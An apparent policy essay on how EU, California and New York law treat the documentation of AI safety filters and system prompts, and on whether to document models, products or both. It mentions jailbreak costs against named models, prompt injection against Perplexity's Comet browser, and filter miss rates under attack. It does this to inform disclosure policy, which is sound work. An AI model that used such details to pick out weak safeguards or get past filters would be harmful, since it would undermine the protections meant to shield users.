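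A researcher who does this still hasn't reproduced claude.ai. In 2025 the published text left out the long instructions for tools such as web search, and no system prompt contains the classifiers, their thresholds or the rules for passing a request to another model. If Anthropic had used prompt modification for its hidden Fable 5 safeguard, it could have changed the text for flagged requests only, and the published prompt would have stayed the same.

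Publishing system prompts also helps attackers, who can write jailbreaks around the exact wording. This probably adds little risk, since users often get chatbots to reveal their prompts anyway. A full description of a filter would be riskier, but xAI can report how often its biology filter fails without publishing the filter, as it did for Grok 4.1.

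## What European and American law asks developers to document

The European Union's AI Act and California's new law on advanced models both require developers to document their models, and a similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in all three laws apply to the model, so it is somewhat unclear how far they cover the filters and system prompts around it. When xAI left its biology filter's error rates out of the Grok 4.20 card in April 2026, neither the AI Act nor the California law specifically required it to publish them.

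### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many different tasks and can become part of many different systems. Neither definition mentions weights, filters or system prompts.

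One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, describes a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act also treats an interface as part of the system. An output classifier is another added part, so it most naturally belongs to the system. On this reading, GPT-6 Astra is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

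An API is harder to classify. The definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so Astra still counts as one when OpenAI sells access to it with classifiers attached. The Act therefore uses "model" both for a network that customers can reach only through OpenAI's filters and for weights that anyone can download.

A company that builds a system on a model is a "downstream provider", even if it developed the model itself. OpenAI therefore has one set of duties for Astra and may have another for ChatGPT.

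The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires developers to write two sets of documents about the model and keep them up to date. The first goes, only on request, to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XI lists its contents, which include the model's tasks, architecture, training methods, data and energy use. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, must also describe their evaluations, their adversarial testing and, where applicable, how the software components fit together. This last item could cover a classifier.

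The second set is for downstream providers, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists its minimum contents. These include the acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and, where applicable, how the model interacts with software "that is not part of the model itself". A developer could describe its filters under this last item, but the annex doesn't specifically require it.

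Article 53 also requires the second set to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The Act doesn't settle whether this includes how often safety filters fail. A company that builds a homework helper on Gemini could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without knowing the failure rate of Google's filters. Google could reply that the filters aren't part of the model.

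Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to produce either set of documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. A hospital that downloads such a model may have only the documentation the developer chose to publish.

The duties for AI systems depend on what the system does. The provider of an ordinary chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and must mark generated content so that software can detect it. These duties, which come from Article 50, don't include a technical description of the chatbot's safeguards. The Commission issued guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

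The Act requires a technical file only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the file covers the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, and the software it works with. The file would cover a classifier inside the screening software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the start dates for the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the Act's main documentation duties concern models.

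### A form without a box for filters

The Act's annexes are short, so on 10 July 2025 the Commission published a more detailed General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign it must show by other adequate means that it meets its obligations.

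The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) applies to signatories whether or not their models have systemic risk. Its Model Documentation Form lists the items from Annex XII and the general part of Annex XI and marks who should receive each one. The form covers distribution channels, licences, intended uses, training, data, computing power and energy. It recommends lengths for several items, such as 400 words on the training process and 100 on how to integrate the model into a system.

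The form has no field for input or output filters, or for the system prompt. It does cover how the developer detects illegal content, including child sexual abuse material, but only in the data used to build the model. Its treatment of energy is also limited to the model. A footnote explains that the energy needed to answer a request depends on more than the model, so the form covers only the computing power that the model itself uses.

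Downstream providers receive their part of the form without asking. They can also request further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer normally has 14 days to respond. The company behind the homework helper could use this right to ask about Gemini's filters, though Google could again object that the filters lie outside the model. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing the information in the form, so parents might never see Google's answer.

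### Filters as safety mitigations

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Its examples of safety mitigations include product-level measures, such as "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" and limiting API access to vetted users, and training-time measures, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse.

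A mitigation must be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. A filter that users can remove, such as Stable Diffusion's, would therefore do little to meet this requirement, though the same filter might be adequate around a hosted model.

The chapter also defines "model" more broadly than most model cards do. One model may have many versions, including versions "with different safety and/or security mitigations". Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would therefore be two versions of one model. A developer assessing systemic risk has to consider the most advanced versions, those with few or no mitigations, and those in wide use.

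Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must describe each version of the model and how mitigations differ between versions, and it must include the system prompt. Products such as Grok have different prompts for different services, and the Safety and Security chapter doesn't specify whether the developer must supply them all.

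The Model Report must also describe every safety mitigation, how it meets the Code's standard of robustness, and its limitations. It must compare the risks with mitigations in place against the risks from the "fully elicited" model, which resembles testing with safeguards on and off. Full elicitation means using methods such as fine-tuning, better prompts and extra tools to find out what the model can do. Testers must be at least as good at this as the likely attackers.

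However, the developer can express its risk estimates in words. It could write that filters reduce a model's risk of helping with biological weapons from high to moderate. The AI Office would learn much less from this than from the share of harmful requests that got past the filters.

Other parts of the chapter should lead developers to report more numbers. The Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Developers also have to test their mitigations, in more depth when the decision to release depends on them. If a model is safe to release only because a classifier blocks help with weapons, the AI Office should see how well the classifier resists attack. A developer can justify testing its filters less if it argues, as Google did for Gemini 3 Pro, that the model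 hasn't reached a dangerous level of capability.

None of this specifically requires developers to document a false positive rate. The drafters recognise in a recital that measures against biological risks shouldn't unduly reduce useful biomedical capabilities, and a developer might list needless blocks among a filter's limitations. But the assessment concerns systemic risk, which doesn't increase when a filter rejects a biologist's question about a virus.

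The subject matter is also narrower than that of many safety filters. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Non-consensual intimate images are only an example to consider when identifying other systemic risks. A filter like the one X added after the Grok image scandal would have to appear in the Model Report only if the developer judged that risk to be systemic.

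A developer normally gives the AI Office its Model Report by the day the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report first. The developer may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it to. On request, it must also describe in detail its safety mitigations and, as far as it knows, how the model fits into AI systems.

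The public gets less, because signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary includes high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the mitigations, so it could look much like the reports Google already publishes under its Frontier Safety Framework. The developer may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to explain what it removed. It may not have to publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed.

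### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

State law also requires American developers to publish some information. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

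SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, so a model can fall under the stricter EU rules without being a frontier model in California.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law. Deploying a model means making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Because the requirement applies to models, a new app built on an old model wouldn't require a report.

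Every frontier developer's report must contain basic facts, including the release date, supported languages, forms of output and intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may put all this in a system card or a model card.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* includes mitigation measures in its summary of what the reports cover. The statute itself covers them only indirectly, by requiring large developers to summarise the steps they took to follow their own "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must publish this framework and comply with it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The framework must describe how they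 apply mitigations and how they use third parties to assess whether those mitigations work. A developer whose framework commits it to using input and output classifiers would therefore have to report on them, but it can choose how much detail to give. The statute does not require an error rate or a comparison with safeguards on and off.

SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, which involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These reports would not cover the instructions on eating disorders and self-harm in claude.ai's system prompt, although those instructions affect far more conversations than a weapons filter does.

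Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore learn that information about a filter is missing and why, which the EU Code doesn't guarantee.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes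 the frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws as identical, with the same definition of catastrophic risk. A developer can probably publish one report, with one set of redactions, for both states.

The New York and California laws differ in some respects. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of New York's other provisions "a marked departure" and notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. California's reporting duties depend more on the statute's wording and on what each developer writes in its framework.

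### Replacing an output classifier

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code and offers a hosted model that counts as a frontier model in both states and as a model with systemic risk under the AI Act. After complaints from biologists, the developer replaces the classifier that checks the model's answers about biology but leaves the weights and system prompt unchanged.

The earlier service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the model alone answers 10 of the harmful ones. The new classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, up from 5%, but wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, down from 0.5%, so false positives fall from about 5,000 to about 1,000. If the classifier's misses are independent of the model's, harmful answers double from 0.5 to 1 on average. The developer may think the change worthwhile, but it still has to determine which documents it must update.

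| Document | Must it change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | No | It has no field for output filters |
| EU description of safety mitigations, kept for the AI Office | Yes | The developer must keep it up to date |
| EU Model Report | Perhaps | It depends on whether the change undermines the case for release |
| EU public summary | Perhaps | It follows the Model Report, where publication is necessary |
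| EU technical file for a high-risk system | Only if the product is high-risk, once those duties apply | The classifier is part of the system |
| California transparency report | Probably not | The weights are the same, but "substantially modified" has no precise definition |
| California frontier AI framework | Only if it no longer matches what the developer does | Frameworks usually describe safeguards in general terms |
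| New York report and framework | As in California, from January 2027 | The state could adopt a more specific rule |

The detailed description of mitigations is the only document that clearly has to change, and the AI Office sees it only on request. An official who doesn't know about the new classifier may have no reason to request it.

Under the Safety and Security chapter, the developer must update its Model Report if the change has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risk. If that justification relied on the old classifier missing no more than 5% of harmful requests, a miss rate of 10% probably undermines it. The developer must identify in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, so a well-written Model Report might already show whether an update is needed. If the developer had argued that the model was acceptable without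 any filter, it probably wouldn't have to update the report. Nor would it if the new classifier were better in both respects.

The deadline depends on whether the trigger is a "deliberate change to a model." If it is, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. For other triggers, it has a reasonable time. A new classifier doesn't alter the network, but it may still be a change to the model because the chapter's definition counts a version with different mitigations as a version of the model. It would therefore be risky to assume that the developer can loosen a filter first and write the report later. The developer has more freedom to tighten a filter in an emergency, since a stronger safeguard is unlikely to undermine the case for release.

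Signatories also have to update the Model Reports of their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" haven't changed, a list that doesn't mention mitigations. "Affordances" includes how a developer configures and offers a model, so the AI Office might decide that the word covers filters. Otherwise, a Model Report could describe the old classifier for well over six months.

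In the two states, the main uncertainty is what "substantially modified" means. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the computing power used for a frontier model, which suggests that a modified version is one with new training. The law also requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is large enough to require a new report, so one company could count a major change to its classifiers while another counts only changes to the weights.

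An old system card could still put the developer in breach of SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. The original card's claim that the classifier caught 95% of harmful requests was true when the developer published it. It is unclear whether the claim becomes misleading if the developer leaves it online without a correction. A dated note, like those in the Astra card's change log, would avoid the problem.

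The developer could also have reached the same result by changing the model. Suppose it keeps the old classifier but retrains the network to refuse less, so that the network alone answers 20 harmful requests instead of 10. If the misses are again independent, the average number of harmful answers is

100 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 1,

the same as with the new classifier. This time, however, the developer has modified the model itself. The EU Code gives further training as an example of a change that may require a new Model Report, and the case for a new transparency report in California is much stronger. Customers would face the same risk of a harmful answer in both cases, but they would be more likely to read about it if the developer had changed the weights.

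Some safeguards fall between the two. With parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which Anthropic's original card for Fable 5 mentioned, a developer trains something new but can leave the original network unchanged. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the result counts as a substantially modified version. New York's new office could define the term for its own state in a rule.

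## Arguments for documenting the model, the product or both

European and American law lets AI developers decide most of what they tell the public about their filters and system prompts. A developer can describe only the model, describe both the model and the product, or publish separate documents that link to each other. It can also withhold some details to keep them from attackers.

### The model alone

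Test results for a model hold as long as its weights stay the same, while results for a product can change overnight. Fable 5's good result on misuse, for example, depends partly on which Opus model answers its flagged requests. Testing models without their products also makes developers easier to compare. If OpenAI and Anthropic run the same jailbreak test with their safeguards off, a large difference in scores probably comes from the models rather than one company's stricter filter.

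One set of model tests can also be useful for many products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks with limited supervision, such as filling in forms on websites. Nearly all rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues point out that this may simplify evaluation, because testers can concentrate on a handful of models. If each agent's developer had to test separately for help with biological weapons, they would repeat much of each other's work.

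The model is also all that matters once someone downloads or steals the weights, as Anthropic warned a state might do with Mythos 5. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that theft will matter more as models improve. If extremists obtained today's models, the risk of biological attacks would increase somewhat, but future models will be much more dangerous. The post also argues that if rivals can immediately steal an AI system that greatly accelerates AI research, its developer can't give safety much priority without risking being overtaken.

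Developers have good reasons to publish results for the model, but those reasons don't justify leaving out the product. Tests with the safeguards off help show what someone who stole the model could do with it, but a parent choosing a homework helper needs to know what the app will tell a child. Results for the model alone are also comparable only if developers test under the same conditions, and xAI's tests of "the underlying model" may have included a system prompt.

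The argument for documenting the product is strongest when the decision to release a model depends on its safeguards. The forum post's title calls such safeguards "load bearing". Google argued that Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable because it hadn't reached a dangerous level of capability, so a card that concentrated on the model could cover most of that argument. Anthropic waited until it had stronger classifiers before offering a model like Mythos Preview to the public. If Anthropic had described only the model, readers would have learned why Fable 5 was dangerous but not why the company thought it could release it.

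Agents add another difficulty because their behavior also depends on their tools, memory and permissions. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators may get "false assurance from model-only documentation". One of their examples is Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which carries out requested tasks on its own. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection from malicious web pages. The harm this can do depends partly on which of the user's accounts the browser can reach, and a card for the underlying model can't cover that. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety tests of Comet itself.

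### The product

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about AI safety have no answer until someone specifies how and where people will use the model. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), appeared in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology.

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may mention an urgent deadline and include a link, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the linked page, which is never shown to the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

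Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in biology. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping one. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. The essay cites research on vaccine hesitancy that found true but misleading information had 50 times the impact of false information.

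They concluded that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model. A company that hosts a model can review accounts, which they considered much easier than building safety into the model, because a reviewer can look at hundreds of requests together and may also have evidence from a real attack. But they complained that developers disclosed so little that nobody outside the companies had reliable evidence of how well this monitoring worked. If they were right that most of the protection comes from the product, a card that covers only the model leaves out most of that protection.

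Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law and policy, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He thought they had made several important points and some incorrect ones. He argued that it makes sense to apply some safety measures to the model and others to the system or the setting in which people use it. He added that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either kind don't help.

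The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write that training models to refuse is not useless, and they limit their argument mainly to misuse. They also accept some exceptions, such as child sexual abuse images, which are harmful however they are used. The two sides still disagree about how often harm depends on context that the model lacks.

Open image generators support O'Keefe's side. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) says that most AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) currently comes from open-source models. The original developer of such a model can't screen users' requests, so it has to rely on measures in the model, and a model card is the natural place to describe them.

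Some of the 2024 essay's examples are also weaker now. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Anthropic now treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. Agents also have more context than the chatbots of 2024 did. An agent that writes a phishing email and then builds the fake login page has both parts of the attack in its context. The essay's general point still holds in many cases, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question.

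The argument from context favours only some product-level measures. A classifier that reads a single email has no more information about the link than the model that wrote it. Account review can provide more context, and so can access rules that require users to explain who they are and what they are working on. In the phishing example, the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend most are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Those usually belong to the recipient's email provider, so even a complete card for ChatGPT wouldn't cover them.

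A developer also can't test every product that customers build on its model. Google Cloud has four adjustable filters, each with three thresholds and an off setting, so there are

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256

possible combinations before anyone writes a system prompt. Publishing a miss rate and a false positive rate for each filter at each threshold would take only 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 numbers, though an operator would still have to test its finished product.

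### Separate documents with links

Developers often change filters and system prompts much faster than weights, and different people may be responsible for each. Google, for example, reviews its models separately from the applications built on them. Responsibility is divided further when several companies are involved. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets its customers build agents by filling in templates. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot adds safeguards, and the customer decides which actions need a person's approval. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot can't anticipate every use. The customer, meanwhile, can't inspect the model. None of the three knows enough to write an accurate card for the whole product.

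Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat propose a "Hazard-Aware System Card" that contains the model card or links to it. It has three essential parts. A blueprint lists the components, the exact version of each model, the path of data through the system and the intended use. A hazard analysis lists the dangers the company found before release, estimates how likely each one is and describes the guardrails against it. The last part records the problems the company has fixed in the current version. Each hazard gets an identifier such as ASH-2025-0142, similar to the numbers security researchers use for software flaws.

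The Red Hat paper illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot for health advice. Users discover they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company makes a separate checking model more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions, and adds a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to defer to a medical professional when such trends come up. The weights have not changed, so the model card can stay as it is. The system card moves from version 1.2 to 1.3, with a dated entry that identifies the hazard and the changed parts. Customers would see the new version, whereas current law may require a developer to describe such a change only to the EU's AI Office, on request.

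To avoid the manual updates that worried Procope and colleagues, Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to generate the card from existing records of model versions, filter settings and test results whenever a company builds a new version of the product. The card would be machine-readable, so a customer could automatically block an update that, for example, went back to an older version of a filter or left a known hazard unfixed.

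The example also has a weakness, because the entry for version 1.3 describes the guardrails as stronger but gives no error rates. Readers can't tell how many dangerous answers still get through, or whether the chatbot now refuses to answer a patient who asks about a treatment that a celebrity has discussed in public. Software can easily copy a filter's version number into a card, but someone has to design a test to measure the filter's error rates.

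The proposal also leaves companies to decide how much to disclose beyond the essential parts, and to assign their own hazard numbers until a central body exists to do it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to duplicate numbers and confusion about which products a hazard affects.

Separate documents can also leave nobody responsible for testing the parts together. Even if each part tests well, readers can't tell how many requests get past both, as in the earlier example of 100 harmful requests. The company that runs the service is best placed to measure this, so its system card should include the combined result. Links can mislead too, as when the Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to safeguards that Google described for a different list of products. Red Hat's version numbers would help, because each system card would specify which model and filter it covers.

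### Could attackers use the documentation?

Attackers can read a system card as easily as customers can. Someone who has a copy of a classifier and knows its threshold can try thousands of prompts in private and submit only one that passes. OpenAI kept its full report on Astra's safeguards private for this kind of reason. Kale and colleagues add that even a card that doesn't explain how any safeguard works can help offenders find the models with the weakest protection.

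Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply by pointing to the history of open-source software. Early critics feared that published code would help attackers, but in Red Hat's account, openness led people to find more flaws and fix them sooner. They recommend "open design and closed exploit details". Companies would publish the system's design, evaluation methods and main hazards. They would share red-team prompts, filter thresholds and instructions for bypassing safeguards only through trusted channels.

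The comparison with software is only partly convincing. A patch can often remove a software flaw completely, but retraining a classifier usually only makes a type of mistake rarer, so a published weakness may remain useful to attackers for longer. The Red Hat proposal is also inconsistent about thresholds. Its passage on security keeps them out of public view, but another passage includes them in the information that software should copy into the card.

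The risk depends on which details a developer publishes.

| Information about a filter | Use to a customer | Use to an attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects it covers | Shows whether the product needs another filter | Shows what the filter ignores | Meta lists 14 categories for Llama Guard 4 |
| Share of harmless requests or answers it blocks | Helps predict interruptions | Very little | OpenAI reported 10.4% for DALL·E 3's classifier for racy images on one test set |
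| Share of harmful requests it misses | Shows how much protection to expect | Shows whether the service is an easy target | xAI reported 3% for biology in the Grok 4.1 card |
| Share it misses under a particular attack | Shows where to add other defences | Suggests which attack to try | xAI reported 20% for biology with prompt injection |
| Thresholds, keyword lists and working jailbreaks | Little, unless the customer adjusts the filter | Makes it possible to rehearse an attack | DeepSeek doesn't publish its keyword list |

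xAI's error rates for Grok 4.1's filter and DeepSeek's paired results for R1 show that developers can publish what a filter covers and how often it fails without revealing the details that an attacker would most want. The false positive rate is the easiest to defend, since it mainly concerns people with harmless requests. Security gives developers little reason to withhold it.

Publishing results for a particular attack requires more care, because an attacker who reads that a filter has a 20% miss rate with prompt injection learns what to try first. A developer could improve the filter first, then publish both the old and new miss rates. Security researchers often do something similar with software flaws, giving the company time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly.

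Even an overall miss rate could help attackers pick out weak models, which is Kale and colleagues' concern, but attackers can also find those models without a card. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Secrecy about a weak filter may therefore hide more from customers than from attackers, as it did with Stable Diffusion.

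A published rate also needs a description of the test. A developer can get a low miss rate by choosing easy requests, so readers need to know roughly how many requests there were, who wrote them and which languages they covered. The developer can keep the requests private, which prevents others from training a filter to pass that test.

Developers often can't measure what share of child sexual abuse material their filters miss, because deliberately generating such images is illegal in the United States, even to test a safeguard. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test substitute concepts or avoid this kind of testing, and that no public benchmark exists for the classifiers. A developer could still publish its results on the substitutes and explain why they may not predict how the filter performs against real offenders.

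### What surveys of published documentation have found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish, using 100 indicators that range from the sources of their training data to the protection of whistleblowers. Seven companies submitted reports about their own practices, and the researchers collected the information for the other six. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed the indicators considerably, which may explain part of the fall, but some companies had also stopped publishing information that they used to disclose.

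Only a few of the indicators concern the product. One is whether the company discloses the default system prompt for at least one channel. Others cover safeguards against attacks in the company's own products and the protections it offers to outside developers and businesses. Wan and colleagues also include an indicator for evidence that mitigations work, but it covers only mitigations applied in post-training, which change the model's weights. By these definitions, a company could satisfy the product indicators by describing its filters without giving an error rate. The overall scores are therefore a poor measure of how well companies document their filters.

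The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Anthropic's transparency as industry-leading because the company publishes both its system prompts and the specifications for how its models should behave.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used language models to do the scoring in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They first examined the documents of five leading developers and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. The researchers then listed what a good card should cover, based partly on the EU AI Act and an earlier edition of the transparency index. They say the list has 23 subsections, but their table shows 36.

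For each of 50 models, their software searched the web for documentation on every item. Three language models then judged by majority vote whether the information was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. This cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on three items, each worth 4 points per model, or 200 across all 50. They lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 on child safety.

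xAI was near the top of this ranking and at the bottom of the transparency index, although both appeared in December 2025. The two surveys reward different things. In the Atlas, 45% of the score depends on safety tests and critical risks, which xAI's short cards mostly concern. In the index, 34 of the 100 indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model. The Atlas results are also less certain, because Mamirov and colleagues don't report comparing the language models' judgements with those of people.

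The Atlas covers filters even less than the index does. Risk mitigation is a single item worth 4% of the score, so a developer could leave its filters undocumented and still score 96%. Product-level measures have no item of their own.

Kale and colleagues chose 14 popular image and video generators from two public leaderboards. They checked by hand whether each had a card, and whether the card reported tests relating to children, sexually explicit content and CSAM.

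| Generators | What the public card covers |
|---|---|
| Sora and Sora 2 | All three subjects |
| DALL·E 3 | Explicit content only |
| Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL and Z-Image | None of the three |
| Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika and Luma | No card |

The audit didn't check for descriptions of filters, and Kale and colleagues warn that a missing card doesn't mean missing safeguards. But a company looking to add an image generator to a children's app would have found no test results on these subjects in the cards of 11 of the 14.

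*The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives the most direct evidence on product documentation because its researchers recorded information about each agent rather than the model underneath. Seven of its researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, using public information from before the end of 2025, and a second person checked every entry. They didn't test the agents. They gave the developers four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

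Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. The proportion was much higher for the eight fields on safety.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat apps with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

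The companies behind 25 of the 30 agents published no results from their own safety tests, and nine agents had no documented guardrails. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tested its agents' security but didn't publish the method or the results. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although Staufer and colleagues count two in one passage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also train the models inside these agents, so they could have put the same information in the models' cards. None of the companies that built agents on another developer's model had published such a card, although that developer can't describe the tools, permissions and filters they add. Microsoft may be a partial exception. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, its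 Transparency Notes for Copilot products cover the data the products use, their safety boundaries and how they can fail.
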